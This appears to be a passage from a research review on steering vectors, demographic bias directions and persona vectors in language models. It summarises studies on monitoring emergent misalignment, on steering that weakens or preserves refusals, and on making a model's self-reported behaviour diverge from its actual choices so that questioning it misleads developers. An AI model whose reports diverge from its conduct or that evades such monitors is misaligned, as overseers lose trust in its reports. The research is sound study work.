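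Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used similar edits to detect bias rather than remove it. They removed explicit signs of gender or race from the text, set the activation's position along the corresponding direction to a range of values, and recorded how the decisions changed. In credit scoring, college admissions, medical diagnosis and simulated trials, the decisions depended substantially on this position, even where changing words in the prompt had suggested little or no bias. This result alone shows only that moving the activation would change the decision. To connect it to real inputs, Cyberey and colleagues altered the text in a different way and found bias that the first word changes had missed.

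### Why the models favour anyone

Karvonen and Marks found that swapping the names on the résumés changed the decisions without any intervention inside the models. The models were therefore disposed to treat the groups differently, at least across those résumés and prompts. Editing the race and gender directions then removed most of the difference, which supports the further claim that the decisions depended on the information the edit changed.

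The edit can't show why the models use that information in Black applicants' favour. Two models could both add a small bonus to an applicant's score based on the applicant's projection on the race direction, one because human raters rewarded this during training and the other because it imitates the predicted behaviour of a recruiter at a large technology company. Moving every applicant to the midpoint would give them all the same bonus in either model, so the edit would have the same result in both.

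Changing the prompt can test some explanations for the gaps. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page was responsible, so they deleted it from the prompt. The gaps remained about as large. They also appeared with a prompt about a job at Palantir in Texas.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names sounded Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts included real job postings but no text about company culture, so the study doesn't show whether such text would bring a gap back in the newest models.

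Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and norms, reversed the bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They compared models before and after post-training and found that it made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large.

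## Can a model hold a bias that its answers do not show?

One way to test a model for hiring bias is to swap the names on a résumé and count the interviews each group gets. Even if the counts are equal, the model may still process the two groups differently. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) calls a difference in a model's internal representations intrinsic bias and a difference in its answers or decisions extrinsic bias. Fuentes and Mueller call intrinsic bias latent and report finding it in three small open models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B.

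### An expertise score for the user

They use the expertise score described earlier, which comes from contrasting sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with ones like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of the sentences names a profession, so the score should track general competence.

GPT-5 wrote 2,000 work questions for the experiment, 100 for each of 20 common occupations. Fuentes and Mueller added a sentence about the user to each question and had the models answer it five times. They then compared the expertise score with the reading level of the answers, measured as the average of two standard readability formulas. One formula uses sentence and word length, and the other uses sentence length and the share of words a fourth-grader would not know. As a check, they scored articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced learners of English,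 which averaged 8.8, 10.0 and 10.7.

Steering along the expertise direction at a middle layer made the answers harder to read, and steering against it made them easier. The edits were large, at five or ten times the average difference between the expert and novice sentences. In a second check, without steering, the score was higher for nearly all the professions when the user claimed a relevant profession rather than an unrelated one, such as a carpenter rather than a nurse asking about carpentry.

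Fuentes and Mueller then changed only the user's stated demographics, by adding phrases such as "I'm a woman". In Gemma-2 2B, the score was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2 9B, it was high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations inside these models.

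### Conflicting statements about race and gender

The paper's text describes latent effects of race and gender, but the caption of the chart that displays them reports no significant differences between genders or races. Both could be true, because an appendix shows that the gaps vary widely by occupation, and they may cancel out in the average. But with 20 occupations, three models and several attributes, some gaps would look significant by chance.

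Another appendix combines race and gender. In Gemma-2 9B, scores were higher for Black and Hispanic women than for other groups and considerably lower for White men. If this pattern is real, it contradicts the usual stereotype about who is competent.

Some of the differences also appeared in the answers. The models gave slightly more complex answers to Asian users, and in most professions they gave more complex answers to high-income users than to low-income ones. The expertise direction may not explain this income bias. In Gemma-2 9B, low-income users had high expertise scores, so if that model also gave them simpler answers, a low expertise score was not the reason.

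### Hiring decisions with and without steering

To see whether the direction matters in another task, Fuentes and Mueller had the models accept or reject applicants for an IT job, using 111 résumés with four names each. These are the shares of applicants accepted:

| Model | Steered towards expertise | No steering | Steered away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
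| Gemma-2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The edit can clearly change decisions, although the paper has no random control. The effect may not be specific to expertise. Steering Llama along a direction for collaboration raised its acceptance rate to 100%, and steering against it lowered the rate to 85.4%. A direction for adaptability had similar effects. Most of the directions for work-related traits point roughly the same way, so they may all partly reflect a favourable overall impression of the applicant.

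Llama's unsteered decisions also show why steering is weak evidence about what a model normally does. Steering the expertise score upward makes Llama accept more applicants, but without steering, the applicants it rejected had slightly higher scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16).

The main text says that the internal signals in the hiring task differ between demographic groups even though the hiring rates do not. The appendix contradicts this, reporting no significant difference by race or gender in either the signals or the hiring rates. In Gemma-2 2B, the average expertise score ranged from 34.91 to 35.07 across the four combinations of race and gender, and the model accepted between 52 and 56 of the 111 résumés from each group.

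The hiring experiment therefore gives no good evidence of latent race or gender bias, but it doesn't rule it out. Llama accepted 95% of applicants, which left little room for a gap between groups. Fuentes and Mueller also built a second direction from résumés that were relevant or irrelevant to the job. Gemma-2 9B's average score along this direction was about 16.0 for Black applicants and 15.4 for White ones. They do not count this difference as significant, but it is the largest in the table and is worth testing by comparing scores for the same résumé under different names.

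### How post-training changes the decisions

Wang and colleagues began with differences in behaviour and then looked for their source. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models and 9 base models, which have had no post-training. Each model made 70,800 choices between two fictional applicants, across 177 US occupations. The résumés explicitly stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status, and the qualifications varied, so a regression could estimate how much each attribute affected the choices.

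The instruction-tuned models selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male ones, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. These percentages compare the two candidates' chances of being selected, so 13% means the models chose the woman over the man about 53% of the time. In past field experiments, by contrast, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones.

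Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. The table expresses the regression weights as the chance of beating an otherwise identical candidate and as the amount of work experience that would have the same effect.

| Candidate | Chance of selection, base | Chance after post-training | Worth in work experience, base | Worth after post-training |
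|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 50.6% | 53.2% | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black | 50.5% | 52.4% | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

The regression weights for female and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the weight against disabled candidates grew 2.5-fold. But the base models chose almost at random, and the weights on education, grades and other qualifications also grew, by factors of 3.4 to 4.5. Much of the growth therefore comes from the models choosing less randomly overall. Relative to the weight on any of the study's five qualifications, the advantages for female and Black candidates still rose, but the disability penalty shrank.

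Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. A disabled applicant facing an equally qualified rival is worse off after post-training. It would be wrong to infer from this that post-training made disability matter more relative to merit.

The matched pairs are good evidence that post-training causes these changes, because the two models in each pair share an architecture and, with one partial exception, the same base model. (Wang and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.) But we can't tell from them which part of post-training is responsible because, as *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) points out, a public instruction-tuned model combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers with training on preferences between answers.

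Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of training. They gave each version a worker's occupation and education, had it write a story about the person, and recorded the character's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Part of the first increase may come from the prompt, because the base model was given the opening of a story to continue and the later versions were given an instruction. The later versions all had the same prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their figures overlap.

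Post-training can also make the effect of a stated identity differ between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave models a demographic profile and measured whether their judgements moved closer to those of real people in that group. In 11 base models, the judgements moved closer on average for every group. In the instruction-tuned versions, they still moved closer for White people and men, but moved further away for Black people, Asian people and women.

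### Following the decision through the layers

Wang and colleagues also looked inside Olmo-3-32B, a larger model from the same family. Their procedure was:

1. Write a prompt comparing two candidates, both described as male, White and non-disabled, and record the last token's activation at every layer.
2. Change one label for the first candidate, for example from "male" to "female", and record the activations again.
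3. Subtract the first activation from the second at each layer, and project the difference onto the direction that separates the answer "1" from the answer "2".
4. Average the result over 1,770 pairs of candidates.
5. Do the same for the base model and subtract its values from those of the instruction-tuned model.

The direction in step 3 comes from the model's own output weights. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. If w₁ and w₂ are the vectors for "1" and "2", the measure at a given layer is

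effect = (h_changed − h_original) · (w₁ − w₂)

A positive value means that the new label pushes the model towards choosing the first candidate.

| Shift due to post-training, Olmo-3-32B | Female | Black | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | +0.267 | +0.440 | −0.083 |
| Average over all layers | +0.094 | +0.184 | +0.049 |

All three shifts were close to zero in the early layers and diverged in the deeper ones. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the shift for disability is the least favourable, and it is in both rows. But its average over all layers is positive, so post-training pushed against disabled candidates only in the deeper layers.

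This measure shows where a preference for an answer builds up, but it would be a poor detector of hidden bias. At the final layer, it nearly equals the difference between the two answers' scores, so it has to agree with the model's decisions. At earlier layers, it picks up only what already points towards "1" or "2". The model could represent race strongly along some other direction and the measure could still be zero.

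### The link to training data

Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so Wang and colleagues could check how often each group appears in it. They used language models to classify 110,295 safety examples, about 5% of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples about how people in a group are or should be treated, where disability was 22% less common than gender and 33% less common than race. Among examples that advocate a group's equal standing, disability was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race.

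The link between these shares and the hiring results is only a correlation across three groups in one dataset. Nobody has changed the shares and retrained the model. A shortage of examples could explain why disabled candidates had a smaller gain than others, but not why they had a loss. The rankings also don't fully match. Examples about treatment were more common for race than for gender, but the ten matched pairs showed a larger advantage for women than for Black candidates.

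Gadhia and colleagues report that words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in the same fine-tuning dataset, and that most mentions of the occupations they studied were associated with men. Neither pattern explains the jump in female characters after supervised fine-tuning.

### Less awareness of race, more stereotyped answers

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that Llama 3 was more biased when it represented race less. They tested the 70B model with explicit prompts, which asked whether it agreed with a statement linking "black" to, say, a revolver, and implicit prompts, which asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

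| Llama 3 70B | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked explicitly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would make the stereotyped pairing about half the time. Sun and colleagues used the smaller 8B model to investigate why post-training made the pairings more stereotyped. They took activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the base version favoured neither answer strongly, but those from the post-trained version favoured colour.

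Sun and colleagues then replaced the post-trained 8B model's activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the edit worked best in early layers. They suggest that the model's safeguards respond only when it represents the words as racial. Their evidence fits this explanation, but they did not observe the safeguards directly.

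Sun and colleagues count pairing "black" with "guilty" as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. If the model reads "black" as a colour, though, the pairing is arguably not a judgement about Black people. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained 70B model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, so the results don't show that it would treat Black applicants worse. The amount of information about race inside a model is a bad measure of bias, because the results show that more of it can go with less stereotyped answers.

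### When an internal difference deserves the name

Fuentes and Mueller define bias as a mechanism by which irrelevant attributes, such as race, affect a model's internal reasoning about a person's capabilities. By this definition, a model can be biased even if those attributes never change its answers. But it is hard to show that a shift in a projection reflects reasoning about capabilities. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the activation, which slightly changes its projection on almost any direction. To count as evidence of bias, the shift along the expertise direction would need to be larger than the shifts along random directions.

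The main argument for calling such a difference a bias is that it may affect one task even if it has no effect in another. Suppose a model accepts an applicant when its score for "Yes" exceeds its score for "No", and belonging to group A adds 0.1 to the "Yes" score. If every applicant is well above the cut-off, the model accepts them all and the acceptance rates are equal. With weaker applicants or a stricter cut-off, the model accepts some people in group A but rejects otherwise identical people in group B. This may have happened in the commercial models that Karvonen and Marks tested, where the gaps widened when the prompt allowed only the top 10% through. In such a case, the model was disposed to favour one group even when the acceptance rates were equal, and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" could have revealed this without any analysis of its activations.

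*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that shifts inside a model accompany changes in its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned three models on harmful and harmless examples and blended the results to get a range of versions from safe to harmful. They then measured whether sentences about a social group had moved closer, inside the model, to negative sentences such as "This person is unreliable." This shift correlated with an increase in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. However, the training deliberately made some versions much more harmful, so the correlation may be weaker for the subtle biases of an ordinary model. Jeliński and colleagues also caution that a difference in how two models encode a group is not in itself evidence of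 discrimination.

The argument against such a bias is that a model may represent a fact without ever using it to anyone's disadvantage. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. When eight models divided 100 points among levels of social status, seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 points. But when the same model scored identical applications for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities under the two kinds of surname, the average scores differed by 0.01 points.

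Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict the difference in decisions, though the correlation of 0.20 is too uncertain to interpret with so few models. The study also measured associations from the models' answers, not their activations. Still, it shows that a model can reproduce a stereotype in detail and yet make a decision that the stereotype barely affects.

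A disposition is a tendency across a stated range of circumstances, so an internal difference should be called a bias once someone can name ordinary prompts under which it leads the model to treat people differently. The income gap in Fuentes and Mueller's experiment is a bias by this standard, whether or not it passes through the expertise direction. The race and gender differences in the experiment do not yet qualify, but they are reasons to test more prompts, particularly ones with borderline applicants.

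It is harder to say whether a model holds a hidden bias when the bias appears only after further training. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that some models that seemed debiased became more biased again after retraining, and that gender was easier to extract from the activations of models whose debiasing had been superficial. Retraining creates a new model with its own dispositions, so the later bias was not strictly a disposition of the old one. But a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own hiring records still has good reason to check first how easily gender can be extracted from the model's activations.

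## What is a persona vector, and how reliable is it?

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait in the model's own answers, such as sycophancy, malice or hallucination (making up facts). The race, gender and expertise directions described earlier mostly track attributes of a person in the text, such as a job applicant or a user. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and other researchers have since applied the method to dozens of traits.

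### From a trait description to a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, restate the standard procedure:

1. Describe the trait, and have a language model write five instructions that encourage it, five that discourage it, and 40 questions that might bring it out. Keep 20 of the questions for testing.
2. Put each instruction in front of each of the other 20 questions, and have the model under study answer every combination ten times. This gives 1,000 answers with the trait encouraged and 1,000 with it discouraged.
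3. Have a second model, the judge, score every answer for the trait and for coherence. Discard incoherent answers and any that went against their instruction.
4. Average each remaining answer's activations over its tokens at one layer, then take the difference in means, encouraged minus discouraged. This is the persona vector.

One question used for malice, known as "evil" in this literature, is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An answer that passes the filter might be to keep the money and return the empty wallet.

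The activations come from answers the model wrote on instruction, so the vector captures the difference between acting out a trait and acting out its opposite. A model that never flatters anyone unless told to can still yield a sycophancy vector. The vector's existence is therefore evidence that the model can show the trait, but not that it is disposed to.

The procedure depends heavily on the judge. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had people compare pairs of answers to which the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had given very different scores. The raters agreed with the judge 91% of the time, though such pairs are easy to tell apart. The researchers also rebuilt the vectors with a different judge. For every trait, the old and new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they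 are at right angles.

The experiments also tested steering with random directions and with vectors built from the same answers after shuffling the labels. The real vectors raised trait scores three to ten times as much as these controls did, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

### Monitoring, screening and steering

Researchers monitor a model by projecting its activations onto a persona vector as it writes. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Persona Vectors in Games*, using Qwen2.5-7B and a vector for altruism. Prompts that encouraged altruism produced higher projections, but prompts that encouraged self-interest produced about the same projections as no prompt. The model may be selfish by default, or selfishness may lie along a different direction. Either way, a user can't tell from a low projection whether someone has instructed the model to be selfish.

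Developers can also monitor a model during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) rebuilt the evil vector to watch for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Two classifiers that used the model's projection onto this vector had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, but missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the real cases. A monitor that combined seven traits balanced the two error rates better.

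Screening training data works the same way, but before training starts. A developer runs each example through the model, projects the activations onto the vector, and inspects or removes the examples with high scores. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list this among the uses of persona vectors but did not test it. A sycophancy vector might also flag replies that are merely warm, if warmth was more common in the sycophantic answers used to build it than in the non-sycophantic ones.

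Researchers who steer with a persona vector usually add it at every token of the answer. Heyman and Vandeputte compared this with instructing the model to show the trait. They adjusted the steering until the steered answers were as coherent as the instructed ones, then averaged the trait scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Average trait score at equal coherence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
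|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

An instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard persona vector changes them equally at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to reproduce the changes that an instruction causes, with a small probe to set the strength at each token. These vectors closed the gap, but trained vectors with a constant strength did almost as well when applied at every layer, so varying the strength can't explain most of the improvement. If a standard persona vector steers a model weakly, the cause may be how researchers built and applied it, and the model may still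 have a direction that steers the trait well.

### Persona vectors appear early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Models at this stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".

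Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the model couldn't yet write text coherent enough for the procedure to work. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect almost at once, while a vector for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

The early vectors pointed well away from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3), but they could still steer the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training draws out personas that pretraining has already formed. The result was less clear in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil vectors taken before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

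These steering effects required large edits. For most traits in OLMo-3, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. At the end of pretraining, it raised the average evil score for sentences about Alex from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The scores varied so widely that many answers must have barely changed.

A model trained to predict novels and online arguments has to represent malice to predict what a malicious character will say. An evil vector in a base model is evidence of this knowledge. Both the knowledge and the vector can remain when developers train the model to behave well, even if its dispositions change a great deal. In OLMo-3, for example, preference training reduced the effect of adding the evil and sycophancy vectors, but both still worked.

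### The Assistant direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the helpful character a chat model plays by default. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. With five prompts per role, this gave 1,200 answers for each. After a judge had removed the answers that didn't fit the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each role and defined

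Assistant axis = μ(default answers) − average over roles of μ(role)

They also analyzed the role averages with principal component analysis, the method that produced the first gender direction in word embeddings. In all three models, the first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default assistant near the consultants' end. The Assistant axis pointed in a similar direction to this component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

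Lu and colleagues then took the axis from chat models, added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly or kind. The axis was therefore already linked to helpful human characters before post-training, and Lu and colleagues suggest that associations such as being an AI came later.

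This doesn't establish that a base model would yield the same axis on its own. In a separate test, the researchers ran the base version of Gemma on answers written by the chat version and found nearly the same main components. But both versions processed the same text, and any model would represent a bard's verse differently from a consultant's advice, so the shared text could account for part of the match.

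Researchers can also use the axis to monitor a model during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The model's projection onto the axis stayed near its usual level in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from the Assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the projection, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one turn to the next.

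Distance from the Assistant end only roughly predicts harmful answers. After one turn in an assigned role, the correlation between this distance and the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

### Default traits and steerable traits

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to audit 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at the strongest steering setting. They call a trait natural, or shown by default, if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it scores below 70 without steering and steering adds at least 10 points. A few traits fit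 neither description.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: default | Qwen3-8B: steerable | gpt-oss-20b: default | gpt-oss-20b: steerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| General character and style (19; 18 in gpt-oss-20b) | 3 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The defaults were mostly traits that a developer would want. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six clinician defaults, among them empathy and trustworthiness. None of the ten undesirable traits was a default. Steering Qwen3-8B produced the largest gains in hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (over-involvement with a patient).

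Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering affects departures from a model's defaults but not the defaults. This pattern is partly inevitable because their scale stops at 100, so a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points. They used only positive steering strengths, so they did not test whether subtracting a vector would weaken a default. They also did not compare against random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and Qwen's.

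The audit's best evidence about dispositions comes from the answers the model gives without steering. Zeng and colleagues tested a shortcut that relied almost entirely on the scores for those answers, and it agreed with the full audit on 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. A judge reading unsteered answers can therefore identify most of the defaults without a persona vector. The vector adds information about what else someone could make the model do by steering it.

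Combining traits is less predictable. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two general traits at once, both came through in 64 of the 171 pairs. One trait dominated in 67 pairs, and both weakened substantially in the other 40, even though each trait in those 40 pairs was steerable on its own. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a single direction for each pair of personality tendencies. Adding the separate directions for the two tendencies only partly reproduced it.

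### Moving a vector to a new task

If a persona vector represents a general trait, it should work on tasks unlike the questions that produced it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested this in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), using 36 writing-style vectors built by the persona-vector method for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector on short general questions, then applied it while the model summarised documents or wrote emails.

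Vectors for a formal tone or bullet points worked well on the original questions in both models, while those for rhyme or a screenplay format did not. Many vectors became weaker on the new tasks, especially summaries, but the vector for tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because a different judge rated the summaries and emails on a different scale. These vectors also control style rather than character traits, so a vector for sycophancy may transfer better or worse than one for rhyme.

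Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, studied the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists measure most often: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and explain every answer. They gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, recorded its activations as it answered unrelated questions, and used linear regression to find the direction in those activations that best predicted each trait score.

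The directions worked well as probes, cleanly separating adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, even though the researchers had used no adjectives to build them. Steering was less dependable. They gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and told it to pick the five that fit it best. Steering along one version of the extraversion direction moved the choices from one end to the other. Steering had no visible effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and it barely changed answers to open-ended questions.

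Frising and Balcells's method may explain some of this weakness. They added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the persona-vector method usually adds it throughout the answer. They also judged the open-ended answers by inspection, which could miss small shifts. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that stronger steering with personality vectors steadily raised a judge's trait scores on held-out questions. Some of its vectors overlapped, however, such as those for being nervous and careless. Together, the results suggest that Big Five directions can steer open-ended answers, but that a direction that detects a trait accurately won't necessarily do so.

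### What models say and how they play

A judge that reads a steered answer mostly scores its wording. Sun and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B play economic games to compare its wording with its decisions. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when the researchers added three times the altruism vector. In its reasoning, it also wrote more about kindness and less about utility.

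The altruism vector changed the choices of at least one model, but the model's choices did not always change in line with its words. In a game where the player makes amends for an earlier loss, the strongest steering tripled the altruism rating of the model's words but raised the payment by only half. In two of the games, steering strongly against altruism made the model offer more money.

Steering with a forgiveness vector raised the model's forgiveness ratings in every game, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in three kinds of game. For example, in a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent around $30. The judge rated this language as highly forgiving, although the model had been more willing to invest without steering.

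Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a wider gap. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two personality questionnaires and two gambling tasks. In the gambling tasks, a player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a bigger reward, but may lose it. Five of their methods, including a simplified persona vector without the judge's filter, built directions from descriptions of personality. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

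| Source of the direction | Changed questionnaire answers | Changed gambling choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own earlier gambling choices | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |

Stronger steering did not close the gap. The directions built from gambling choices did not generalize either. On average, they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other gambling task.

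Sun and Zhang's altruism vector may have done better because it came from moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, which closely resemble the games. They also measured choices differently, by having the model write out a decision with a short justification, while Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the probability of each possible choice. Without random controls in the games, it is hard to say how much of the change in giving was specific to altruism.

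Kocielnik and colleagues also deliberately made models' reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions. They did this by combining a direction that changed gambling with the reverse of one that changed questionnaire answers, and it worked in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who checks a persona vector only by questioning the steered model could therefore be badly wrong about how it will act.

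### Preventative steering

Steering a finished model against a trait requires editing its activations every time it runs. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations only during fine-tuning. The aim is for the vector to supply the trait during training so that the model learns less of it.

Suppose that imitating a set of training examples requires a projection of 6 on the hallucination direction, and the model's own projection is 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise the projection by 4. If the researchers instead add 4 during training, the model can imitate the examples without that change, and its projection returns to 2 once they stop. If they add only 1, fine-tuning still has to raise the projection by 3. This argument assumes that the trait lies mainly along this direction.

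Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how the method affects safety. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination, varying the amount of steering, and then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests in a standard test that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
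|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, hallucination scores after fine-tuning were close to 100%. Most of the fall in attack success came at moderate steering strengths, when hallucination scores were still above 96% in every model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector acted more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. Attack success and hallucination scores measure different things, so comparing how far each fell is a rough guide at best, but the vector clearly had a large effect on something other than the trait it is named after.

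The figures without steering come from models already fine-tuned on the hallucination data. That training alone seems to have weakened the models' refusals, because attack success in Qwen2.5 7B was only 20% after similar fine-tuning on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues did not report attack success for the original models, so steering may have prevented damage without making any model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

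The way the vector is built may explain this. A model told to hallucinate answers questions that it would otherwise decline for lack of knowledge. The hallucination vector may therefore partly represent answering rather than declining. If so, adding it during fine-tuning would reduce how much refusal the model has to unlearn. A comparison with random vectors would help to test this, but the audit didn't include one, and each result comes from a single training run.

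The side effects were sometimes small or unwelcome. A sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy in all three models, but attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model, and was 48% before and after in the larger one. Results also differed between safety tests. After the strongest hallucination steering, the smaller Qwen model still complied with about a quarter or more of the unsafe prompts in a second test. Scores for coherence and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and the trait would have missed these effects.

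### Naming a vector after a trait

Researchers name a persona vector after the description they started with, but the same name can fit several different vectors equally well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built evil vectors for OLMo-3 from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, yet each made the model's text more malicious in all three formats. They also produced different kinds of malice. The vector from descriptions led to more retaliation for wounded pride, while the one from dialogues led to more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

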